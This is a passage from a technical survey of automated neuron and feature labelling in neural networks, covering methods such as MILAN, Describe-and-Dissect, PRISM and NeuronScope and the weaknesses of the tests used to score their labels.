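├─ green     0.50   kept
│   ├─ areas      0.15  →  0.075
│   └─ plants     0.10  →  0.050
├─ animals   0.30   kept
│   ├─ outdoors   0.20  →  0.060
│   └─ standing   0.10  →  0.030
└─ grazed    0.10   dropped
    └─ grass      0.90  →  0.090  (never calculated)
```

The search returns "green areas" and "animals outdoors". "Grazed grass" is more accurate and more probable than either, but the search drops "grazed" before scoring the words that could follow it. It would find the phrase if it kept three candidates for the first word.

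MILAN applies its weighted PMI only after the search has finished, so it cannot recover "grazed grass", which the search has already dropped. If the language model assigns a probability of 0.00001 to "grazed grass" and 0.01 to each of the other two labels, the weighted scores at a lambda of 0.2 are −0.1 for "grazed grass", −1.7 for "green areas" and −1.9 for "animals outdoors". MILAN would choose "green areas", even though "grazed grass" has a much higher score.

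MILAN keeps 50 partial texts at each step, so it's much less likely to drop a good first word than this small search. But it keeps the 50 most probable overall, and many of them may be variations on a few common openings. The search also applies the captioner's full prior, as if lambda were 0, so it favors common wording more strongly than the final score does. This makes an accurate label with rare words harder to find, although the label only has to stay in the top 50 at each step.

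Free text still allows descriptions that the older concept pools rule out. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* notes that MILAN labelled one neuron "splashes of water", and that "splashes" has no clear equivalent among the concepts available to Network Dissection or Compositional Explanations.

### Captions and summaries

Describe-and-Dissect, Bai and colleagues' method, uses ready-made models to write its candidate descriptions. It collects the images that activate a neuron most, along with crops of the regions where the neuron is most active, and the captioning model BLIP describes each one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, shortens the captions and then writes five labels, each one to five words long, for what most of the captions have in common.

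To choose among the five labels, the method uses an image generator to make ten pictures for each and runs them through the network. It ranks the labels by how strongly their pictures activate the neuron and how much the pictures resemble the original exemplars.

The summary is necessary because a caption describes only one image. Without it, a neuron that responds to the colour orange got the label "pile of oranges". But each rewriting can remove information. A property reaches the final label only if the captions mention it, the language model doesn't delete it as an unnecessary detail, and the summary includes it as a common element. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably can't detect some purely visual patterns. For a neuron that seemed to respond to animal ears, the label left out the ears and wrongly mentioned resting.

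The prompt may also affect the wording. It includes two sample labels, "multicolored textiles" and "red-themed scenes". Of the 14 labels that Bai and colleagues show for two early layers in one experiment, seven contain a word ending in "-themed", such as "blue-themed designs" and "green-themed imagery". These neurons may well respond to colours, but the phrasing looks copied from the second sample.

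Testing the five candidates helps only if they differ. In a comparison on 200 neurons, people rated the first candidate 3.84 out of 5 on average, and the candidate that scored highest in the test 3.97. In the earliest layer, the test made no difference, and both averaged 3.54. Bai and colleagues suggest that the candidates there were too similar for the choice to matter. The language model writes all five candidates before the test begins, whereas some other systems let the model revise a label after seeing the results.

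### Search failures and objective failures

A method may produce a wrong label because its search never found a better one, or because it found a better one and scored it lower. Someone who knows a better description can tell these cases apart by scoring it with the method's own formula and comparing the result with the chosen label's score. If the better description scores higher, the search failed, because the method would have selected that description if it had been among the candidates. If it scores lower, the objective failed, and a wider search wouldn't have helped.

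MILAN labelled one neuron "noodle dishes", although its exemplars also include brass instruments. One could calculate the weighted PMI of "food and instruments" for this neuron. If it is higher than the score of "noodle dishes", a larger beam might fix the error. If not, the captioner or the language model needs to change. Describe-and-Dissect failed to connect a neuron with ears. One could add "animal ears" to the five candidates for that neuron and repeat the test with generated pictures.

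Some methods can't score the better description. Network Dissection can't compute an IoU for "vertical rails" until someone marks the rails in the images. This also counts as a failure of the search, but fixing it requires new data.

CLIP-Dissect's results on output neurons help separate errors in the objective from errors in the search. When the candidate list consists of the class names, it always includes the correct answer, so any error must come from the objective. With softened weighted PMI and ImageNet's validation images, the method chose the exact class name for 95% of neurons. The figure was 87% with ordinary weighted PMI and 16% with the cosine similarity between the neuron's activations and CLIP's scores for each name. The list was the same each time, so a poor scoring formula can cause as many errors as a poor list.

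Network Dissection had both problems when the team applied it to a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. Broden's list included the exact names of only 267 of these classes, so the method could not have named the other 98 output neurons correctly. It chose the right name for 44% of the 267, which means that most of its errors there were failures of the objective. CLIP-Dissect did somewhat better with the same list, at 58%.

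La Rosa and Gilpin measured search failures directly by finding the formula with the highest possible IoU. Their algorithm separates pixels with one label from pixels with several, and uses the counts to calculate an upper limit on the IoU that a partial formula could reach if more concepts were added. It can then safely discard any formula whose limit is below the best IoU found so far. Beam search can discard a partial formula that would have led to the best one, because it judges partial formulas by their current IoU. When concepts overlapped in the images, 10 to 40% of the formulas that beam search found were not the best available.

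The resulting formula is optimal only among formulas that add one new concept at a time, and only by IoU on the chosen images. A formula with a higher IoU doesn't necessarily describe the neuron's behavior on other images more faithfully.

Fixing the search can make labels worse if the objective is also flawed. A search with a wider beam could find garbled strings like the one that scored highest in the earlier example with a lambda of 1, so it makes sense to run the check on a sample of wrong labels before widening the beam.

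### The cost of fluency when searching for inputs

In a related experiment, *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) measured how much a preference for fluent text can limit a search. The search was for prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron in the language model Pythia-12B. These prompts are inputs to the network, not descriptions of the neuron. A prompt makes no claim that could be true or false, and it may activate a neuron without showing what the neuron detects.

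The search maximizes

activation − w × log(perplexity)

where w determines how strongly it prefers fluent text. It starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and uses eight values of w between 0.1 and 10. In each of 300 rounds, it creates variants of the prompts by replacing single tokens, choosing from replacements that look promising for the objective, and keeps the best prompt for each value of w. The result is a series of prompts ranging from fluent ones with low activations to nonsense with high activations. For one neuron in an early layer, the series included these:

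| Perplexity of the prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| 42 | −0.05 |
| 82 | 2.59 |
| 263 | 3.93 |
| 2,057 | 5.89 |
| 156,520 | 6.71 |

Ordinary passages of this length have a perplexity of about 40 on average, and Thompson and colleagues consider anything below about 400 normal. Within that range, the highest activation the search reached was 59% of the highest it found overall. The prompt with a perplexity of 82 was "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", so even the more fluent results were hardly natural prose.

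Making prompts more fluent reduced activation more for some neurons than for others. For one neuron in a middle layer, a prompt with a perplexity of 94 reached 84% of the highest activation found. A prompt with a perplexity of 86 reached only 48% for a neuron in a later layer. Thompson and colleagues therefore saw no reliable way to choose w in advance, and let the user pick from the whole series.

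Fluent prompts may appear to activate a neuron less strongly partly because the search fails to find the best ones. The researchers repeated the search 60 times for another neuron, which responds to phrases such as "for example", changing only the random starting prompts. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a perplexity below about 150, the best run reached 8.6, only 16% less than the overall maximum. A single unlucky run could have made fluent prompts look far less effective than they are.

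These percentages don't carry over to descriptions, because strongly activating a neuron is a different task from describing it correctly. But it would be easy to show results for descriptions at several weights too. For example, ranking the same 50 MILAN candidates at several values of lambda would show where the top-ranked label changes. This would take more compute for natural language autoencoders, which optimize descriptions directly, because each penalty weight would need its own training run.

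## Labels written by large language models

To describe a component of a language model, researchers usually put its exemplars into a prompt and have a large language model write down what they have in common. This method has no setting like MILAN's lambda or CLIP-Dissect's word list, which let users see and change part of what steers the wording.

### The method of Bills and colleagues

Current practice goes back to Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the explainer for GPT-2's neurons in 2023. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, describe how the exemplars went into the prompt. Each excerpt was a list of tokens, and each token was followed by a tab and the neuron's activation, rescaled to lie between 0 and 10. An excerpt for a neuron that responds to months might look like this (the numbers are invented):

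```
rent     0
is       0
due      1
in       0
March    9
```

GPT-4 wrote a short explanation from such lists. OpenAI found that more capable explainers got higher average scores, although even GPT-4 did worse than people.

### A prior that nobody sets

The procedure favours probable labels because the explainer samples its words from a probability distribution, although it never calculates how probable a label is. As with MILAN's captioner, the probability of a label combines fit and prior. The procedure doesn't subtract any of the prior, so the prior has its full weight. This prior is the label's probability averaged over all the exemplars that might have followed the same instructions. It depends on the text the model learned from, its later training as an assistant, and the instructions, which are the only one of the three written specifically for describing neurons.

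Developers can set the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens, but it cannot replace lambda. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities already combines fit and prior, and a lower temperature exaggerates both together. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the ratio, so a token that was 10 times as probable as another becomes 100 times as probable.

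One could imitate MILAN by subtracting part of the prior afterwards. One would estimate the prior by averaging the label's probability over prompts containing many other neurons' exemplars, much as CLIP-Dissect does for single words. This requires access to the explainer's probabilities, which most proprietary models don't provide. Choi and colleagues at Transluce ruled out most such models for predicting activations for this reason.

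An explainer generated five labels for one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ". Its exemplars included a notice to shareholders, a software bug report, and passages in Russian and Italian. Three of the labels were generic, describing technical or context-specific words, technical information or official documentation, and stability and reliability. Their scores, which measure the correlation between predicted and real activations, were between 0.01 and 0.08. A label about capital letters scored 0.28, and the fifth label, a list of fragments, scored 0.86.

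The generic labels are reasonable summaries of what the documents are about, which is what people usually want from a summary. A pipeline that picked one of these five labels at random would score 0.25 on average. Choi and colleagues chose this one neuron as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the prior determines the label.

Their remedy was to sample many labels and keep the one with the highest score. The prior then affects only which labels are sampled. If the explainer has a 2% chance of writing the best label on each attempt, 25 attempts find it about 40% of the time and 50 attempts about 64%. If the chance is 0.1%, 50 attempts find it only 5% of the time. Taking more samples is therefore a crude way to reduce the prior's influence, and unusual labels require many samples. In practice, the average score rose quickly over the first few samples and then more slowly, following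 a power law.

### Instructions in the prompt

The instructions given to the explainer model also favor some descriptions over others. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoder features in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Their prompt tells the explainer to "summarize in a single sentence" what activates the neuron and to try "not to be overly specific". The explanation must also cover "most or all activating words".

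The one-sentence rule discourages lists of unrelated triggers. The other two instructions encourage broad labels, and nothing in the prompt discourages them, because it includes only documents on which the feature is active. A label that also fits thousands of documents on which the feature is inactive is still consistent with this evidence.

For example, one of their features was labeled as responding to the lowercase letter "e", alone or inside words. When a language model used this label to predict which of 14 passages activated the feature, it picked all 14, because nearly any English passage contains an "e". Only four of them activated it. The feature probably responds to some narrower set of e's, but the label satisfies the prompt because it covers every highlighted one.

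These instructions can also produce narrow labels. The same prompt includes an instruction to pay attention to capitalization and punctuation, and for another feature the explainer produced a label about the two-letter sequence "ht", as in "HTS" and "Mehta", which picked out the active passages perfectly. Some prompts lead to much shorter labels. For example, *np_max-act-logits*, an explainer on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, has produced the one-word label "inclusion".

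The layout of the prompt also matters. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) reformatted Bills and colleagues' prompt to read more naturally, and reported significantly better explanations with much less computation. The new format takes less computation because a list with a number after every token is at least twice as long as the text itself. The gain in quality comes from more natural input, not more natural labels. An explainer can probably recognize a pattern more easily in ordinary sentences than in text broken up by numbers.

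In 2024, Choi and colleagues left the text intact and put double curly brackets around the most active tokens, which gave higher scores than the older format. Adding more worked examples to the prompt lowered the scores, and so did telling the model to reason step by step. They suspect that scores fell because both changes made the sampled labels less varied. This can't fully explain the effect of the examples, because adding examples lowered scores even when only one label was sampled. Perhaps the explainer copied the style of the examples even when it didn't suit the neuron.

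EleutherAI, a research group, has also tried step-by-step prompts. The steps include listing a few interesting tokens and writing down "general shared features" of the texts before explaining the neuron. An explainer that follows these steps has already written down a common theme when it starts the label, which is a problem if the exemplars don't have one.

### A neuron with two triggers

Suppose a neuron responds to chess moves and to apologies. Of its 20 exemplars, 12 contain chess moves and 8 contain apologies. In a test on 100 other passages, the neuron is active on 20, again 12 with chess moves and 8 with apologies. Of the 80 inactive passages, 30 contain some other stock phrase, such as a greeting. The table uses these invented numbers to compare three labels.

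| Label | Active passages covered | Inactive passages covered | Correlation with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| chess moves | 12 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0.74 |
| short, conventional expressions | 20 of 20 | 30 of 80 | 0.50 |
| chess moves and apologies | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 1.00 |

The third label is correct, grammatical and made of common words, but an explainer will seldom write it unless the exemplars outweigh the prior, because "apologies" is a very improbable continuation of "chess moves and". The first label is natural and its correlation looks reasonable, although it misses one trigger entirely. The second covers every exemplar, and all its errors are in passages that the explainer is never shown. Someone searching a database of labels for neurons related to apologies would not find the first or second label.

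Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL may respond to more than one concept. OpenAI had listed it as possibly responding to a single concept, but *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) found several, including quantities and indefinite articles. These two overlap, since "a week" contains an indefinite article and is also a quantity, so one could argue about whether they are one trigger or two.

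### Several descriptions for one component

PRISM, their method, divides the exemplars into groups before the explainer sees them. It works in three steps:

1. It collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, spread evenly over that range.
2. It turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and sorts the vectors into five clusters.
3. For each cluster, a language model reads the 20 excerpts with the highest activations and writes a short summary of what they share.

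In the chess example, the moves and the apologies would probably be in different clusters, so neither summary would have to mention both. The prior still affects the wording of each summary, but it no longer penalizes combining the two.

Kopf and colleagues tested the descriptions with a version of CoSy that uses generated texts instead of generated pictures. Chance is again 0.5. They compared PRISM with Bills and colleagues' labels on GPT-2 XL and, on the other models, with Output-Centric, which also uses a component's effect on the network's output.

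| Components | Older method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasize the last column, which uses the best of five labels from PRISM but only one label from each older method. A fairer comparison would also take the best of five from the older methods. The average better indicates whether a typical description is true. If a neuron had five triggers and PRISM described each correctly, all five descriptions should score well. Averages near 0.5 suggest that many of PRISM's descriptions don't match real triggers.

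The fixed number of clusters may be one reason. PRISM writes five descriptions even for a neuron with one trigger, and the clusters may then reflect the topics of the excerpts instead of the neuron's behaviour. When Kopf and colleagues increased the number of clusters, the best description improved and the average one got worse. PRISM doesn't have to fit everything a neuron responds to into one sentence, but it may write several plausible descriptions of the same trigger.

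*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary and revises each one using measured activations. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations from the exemplars, then splits them into statements with one condition each, under the instruction "Do not shorten or rewrite the semantics". A clustering program groups similar statements and selects one from each group. GPT-4o then receives each selected statement, along with earlier versions and their scores, and proposes eight new versions. The best one goes into the next round, for up to five rounds.

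Revision of this kind dates back to OpenAI's work in 2023, when GPT-4 improved the scores of its explanations by generating counterexamples and revising the explanations based on the results. In NeuronScope, revision raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested across three models, including from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. The baseline was the same pipeline without revision, so the comparison shows that feedback helps but not whether splitting does. Some of the gain may also come from choosing the best of many versions on the same texts used for scoring. Choi and colleagues' selected labels scored 0.04 lower on average on new texts.

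The revised descriptions show how much the language model still contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to parts of run-together names such as "homedepot". Its revised description adds that such a token serves "to maximize distinctiveness, memorability, and brand identity", a claim about marketing that no activation could confirm. For a neuron that responds to American college towns such as Rolla and Corvallis, one description mentions only "Rolla", another covers towns known for an institution, and a third covers any populated place in the world. All three describe the same trigger at different levels of generality, and the third is probably false.

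Splitting can even preserve a mistake about the prompt. The final description of a neuron that responds to computer code was about missing or oddly placed text inside double curly brackets. NeuronScope's exemplars use these brackets to mark active tokens, so GPT-4o had probably described the markup instead of the code. One of the poor labels for the word-fragment neuron mentions "delimited terms", which looks like the same mistake.

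### Describing effects on the output

All these labels are based on the texts that activate a component. Output-centric methods also give the explainer evidence of how the component affects the network's output. One version multiplies the component's direction by the matrix that converts the network's final activations into scores for possible next tokens. This single calculation gives a list of the tokens that the component makes more likely. Another version runs the network on a few inputs and looks for tokens whose probabilities change when the component is more active. The explainer then describes the list of tokens.

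This evidence can settle questions that exemplars leave open. For example, if the neuron that is active on periods also raises the probability of capitalized words, it is more likely to mark the start of a sentence than to count sentences.

Combining exemplars with both kinds of output evidence worked best in the developers' own test of what activates a feature, and Kopf and colleagues used this version in their comparison. It scored 0.58 on the Gemma Scope features, slightly above PRISM's best description, but only 0.55 on Llama's neurons, so output evidence doesn't reliably improve labels. An explainer must still find a theme in a list of tokens, which provides less context than whole sentences, so the prior may matter more.

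Describing inputs and outputs separately removes one source of vagueness, because a single sentence no longer has to cover both. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *ADAG* for groups of neurons that work together on a task. For inputs, they highlight the earlier tokens that contributed most to the neurons' activations, instead of the token on which the neurons are active. They found that the eight preceding tokens could explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. A label based on the token where a neuron is active and its neighbours can therefore sound complete but leave out what caused the activation.

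ADAG was tested on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Across eight groups of neurons, its descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, and human ones scored 0.78. Its descriptions of outputs averaged 0.81, and human ones 0.65. After selecting the best input and output descriptions, Arora and colleagues have another language model merge them into a summary for readers. This step brings back a preference for natural wording after scoring.

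### Explainers trained on earlier labels

Sampling dozens of labels for every neuron takes a lot of compute, so researchers also train explainers to write good labels on the first attempt. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each set of exemplars from 2,000 neurons, then trained a new version of the model on the highest-scoring label for each set. The original model would have needed 150 samples to match what the trained one achieved with 50.

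The trained version generated descriptions of all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about $0.046 per neuron. On 100 neurons, its best labels had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels that a human expert wrote and could revise using the scores. Training on selected labels changes the prior, partly for the better, because phrasings that predicted activations well become more probable. These include lists of fragments that an ordinary assistant would rarely write.

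Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, go further and leave out the exemplars. They insert a feature's direction into the explainer as if it were a word, and train the explainer to produce the feature's existing label from Neuronpedia. The training loss is

loss = − log p(existing label | feature direction, layer)

averaged over the training features. They wanted to know whether a model can describe its own features better than another model can. The features came from Llama-3.1-8B, and they trained several explainers. The first column of numbers below gives the similarity between new and existing labels, as judged by a language model. The second gives the correlation score for descriptions of whole activation vectors, which the explainers had not seen in training. Both are out of 100.

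| Explainer | Similarity to existing labels | Score on activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target model does much better than Qwen3-8B and, on activation vectors, much better than the larger Llama, even after extra training to translate between the two models' activations. But closely related models do about as well. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57 on similarity, and Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, and being the same model adds little. This still matters in practice, because an unrelated model would have to learn to interpret the information in the target's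 activations.

The loss also rewards the explainer for reproducing the exact tokens of the existing label, so a true description in different words counts as an error. If the existing labels usually begin "phrases related to", the explainer will learn to begin that way too, whatever the feature. Its prior over descriptions will therefore reflect the style of the people or models that wrote the training labels. This is an inference from the loss, and the effect would be easy to measure by training two explainers on labels for the same features written in two different styles.

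The style can pass through several models. Neuronpedia displays the label "instances of the word 'description' or its variations" for a feature from a related Llama-3.1-8B set. GPT-4o-mini wrote this label from a prompt in OpenAI's format of tokens and activations. Choi and colleagues used their trained GPT-4o-mini to write labels for training a smaller Llama-based explainer, which ADAG uses to describe inputs. GPT-4o-mini's habits of phrasing from 2024 may therefore still shape labels in 2026.

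Scoring doesn't necessarily remove these habits. Choi and colleagues used labels written by GPT-4o-mini to train the model that predicts activations, so it may work best with labels in that style. They warn that it could learn patterns that people can't interpret and then give higher scores to labels that are less clear to human readers. When they used a model without this training, their labels still beat the human expert's on 65 of 100 neurons, down from 75.

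An explainer doesn't necessarily reproduce every error in its training labels. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had no similarity to the existing label and judged the existing label to be at fault in 43.5% of cases. For one feature that responds to phrases such as "rather than", Neuronpedia's label was about technical terms for computational processes, while the trained explainer described phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. Training tends to average out errors that vary from feature to feature, because they are hard to learn from the direction alone, but the explainer easily learns a pattern that runs through all the labels.

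## Testing whether a neuron's label is accurate or only sounds right

Researchers check a label's accuracy by having a language model or a person apply it to inputs that were not used to generate it, then comparing the results with the recorded activations. They can also change the component's activation and see whether the network's output changes as the label implies. These tests all miss some errors, and several are worst at catching overly broad labels, which a preference for familiar wording tends to produce.

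### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the test from Bills and colleagues in which a second language model, the simulator, predicts activations from the label. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations b over all tokens of all test passages:

r = Σ (a − mean of a)(b − mean of b) / √( Σ (a − mean of a)² × Σ (b − mean of b)² )

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the activations' relative sizes right.

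Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator makes a prediction for every token. EleutherAI's researchers introduced two tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model reads the label and a passage and predicts whether the component is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label. A common score for both tests is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive examples, where chance is 0.5.

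Detection can't show whether a label picks out the right words. If a neuron is active only on "hereby" and its label is "legal documents", a model can use the label to find most of the active passages, even though the label describes only the text around the word. Fuzzing can catch this error if other words in a contract are marked in some of the inactive examples. Detection, fuzzing and simulation don't show whether the network uses the neuron for anything.

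### Precision, recall and the choice of inactive examples

Precision and recall separate two ways in which a label can be wrong:

precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that fit the label)

recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that activate the neuron)

A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only if both precision and recall are high.

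Suppose a neuron responds to Scottish and Irish surnames. In a text of 100,000 words, it is active on 40 words, of which 36 are such surnames and four are related words such as "tartan". The text contains 400 names of people in all. The table compares a broad, familiar label with a narrow, odd one, using invented numbers. In this example, the neuron is either on or off, and the simulator applies each label correctly.

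| | "names of people" | "surnames beginning with Mc" |
|---|---|---|
| Words that fit the label | 400 | 20 |
| Active words among them | 36 | 19 |
| Precision | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Correlation on the whole text | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Correlation on the 40 active words and 40 random inactive ones | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The last two rows rank the labels in opposite orders. On the whole text, the broad label, "names of people", is wrong about 364 names. These make up only 0.4% of the inactive words, so a random sample of 40 inactive words usually contains none of them, and the test misses the label's errors. Even the accurate label, "Scottish and Irish surnames", would only tie with the broad one on the small sample, although it would score 0.95 on the whole text. A test that draws its inactive examples at random therefore can't correct a prior that favours broad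 labels. It needs to include near misses, in this case surnames from other countries.

### The best-scoring labels for GPT-2 XL

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, looked for such errors in the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons in total, or 0.6% of the model's neurons, somewhat more than OpenAI had announced.

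In one test, researchers measured precision by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a label and write a sentence around each. They measured recall by searching a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand and removed ambiguous ones. The labels averaged a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, with an F1 score of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0.

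Many of the incorrect labels name a familiar category that is broader than what the neuron responds to. One neuron, which GPT-4 had labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not on "herself". Another, labelled "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

The test used a strict standard that counted any activation above zero as active. GPT-4 had written the labels mainly from strong activations, so weak activations may explain part of the low recall. Among the 300 labels, the F1 score was almost uncorrelated with the simulation score (−0.1). This is less surprising given that every label in the sample had a high simulation score, so the scores varied little.

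Huang and colleagues also explain how a bad label can get a high simulation score. OpenAI's team scored each neuron on ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001", which has a precision of 0.5 if the two years are equally common in the test. The error shows up only if at least one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of catching the error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

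They then tested whether the neurons affect the network's output in the way their labels imply. In their example, the network completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They record the neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is", then run the 2023 sentence with that activation in place of the original. If the neuron carries the year, the network should now answer 2001.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels by swapping the activations of whole groups of neurons. The tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and included tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming capitals. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by label had about the same effect as swapping random ones, though labels about numbers did better than chance. Choosing the neurons whose measured activations best matched the concept worked far better than choosing by label or at random.

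This is good evidence that people shouldn't use these labels to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that the labels misdescribe what activates the neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had the required effect, so even a perfectly accurate label for one neuron would have failed the test. An intervention can also miss an effect if the neuron matters only for tasks that nobody tried.

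Some labels are fluent but too vague to test easily. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". One label refers to "pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta or mozzarella. Another refers to sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium for labels.

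The figures are for GPT-4's labels from 2023 and don't apply to current explainers, but the weakness in the scoring doesn't depend on which model wrote the labels.

### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct label for a real neuron, so a label may score low because the test is flawed. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* by building more than 2,000 functions whose behaviour they knew. Of these, 1,000 operate on numbers, 1,000 operate on strings of letters, and the rest imitate parts of a language model. Some of the imitations score how closely a word relates to one or two hidden concepts, and others apply a factual relation, such as matching a country to its capital. A language model, Vicuna-13B, runs the imitations fairly reliably. It gave an average score of 0.85 to words that people had listed for a concept and 0.08 to words for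 other concepts.

An explainer sees only a function's inputs and outputs and must describe the function. For the concepts and relations, an evaluator then reads the description and picks which of three examples fits it, so random guessing would be right one time in three. The table gives success rates for GPT-4.

| Evidence available to GPT-4 | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that it chose itself | 0.56 | 0.78 |
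| Ready-made exemplars only | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Exemplars first, then its own inputs | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Across the benchmark, the best explainer that chose its own inputs failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often described the general behaviour but missed exceptions. Some relations had a gap, as in a function that gives a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. Explainers could miss such small gaps even though some prompts explicitly asked about unusual intervals. Those prompts also asked for a "good simple description" that explains most of the behaviour, which encourages an explainer to leave exceptions out.

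A sample run shows how a label can widen to a more familiar category. The function's hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 tested "car" and "bus", which scored about 0.98, and "train", which scored 0.13. It then labeled the function as responding to ground transportation vehicles, even though that category includes trains.

The explainers also tended to start with familiar words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or to *The New York Times*. When GPT-3.5 started with supplied examples instead, its success rate on concepts rose from 0.39 to 0.88.

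The results for the string functions show that a loose description can pass a multiple-choice test. GPT-4's descriptions let an evaluator pick the right example out of three for 82% of these functions, but its code reproduced the outputs exactly for only 23%. If a function reverses a word and then changes one letter, the description "reverses the word" would probably still lead the evaluator to the right example, while code that only reverses the word would fail. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that unspecific or slightly wrong descriptions pass the multiple-choice test more easily. Some of the gap may also come from GPT-4's limitations as a programmer.

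The benchmark probably favors explainers with a strong prior, since people chose the hidden concepts from categories that already have names. It can't measure how well explainers describe a neuron that responds to something without a name.

### High scores from networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether high scores show that an explainer has found something the network learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then on three versions of the same models with random weights. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). The third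 used the weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word had no consistent representation.

For each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored more clearly below the trained ones.

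This doesn't mean that the labels were false. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its exemplars. The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. It tended to be lower in the random models. In the trained model, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract.

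A random network still treats a given word in roughly the same way each time, so a feature may respond to "because" even though the network was never trained. Its label, "the word 'because'", is accurate, familiar and easy to test. A high average score may therefore mean only that many features have simple behaviour. Paulo and Belrose (2026) similarly argue in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scores based on written explanations don't separate the quality of the explanation from how interpretable the feature is. The same problem affects any comparison of labelling methods that uses different features for each method.

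### Scores that don't depend on the label

The test data may also reveal the correct answers without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each active example was a window of 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

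Neuronpedia hadn't saved which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software and had to infer its version. If the marks on inactive examples were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880. Inactive examples had more marks than active ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, and a rule that used only the number of marks, not their positions, scored 0.969.

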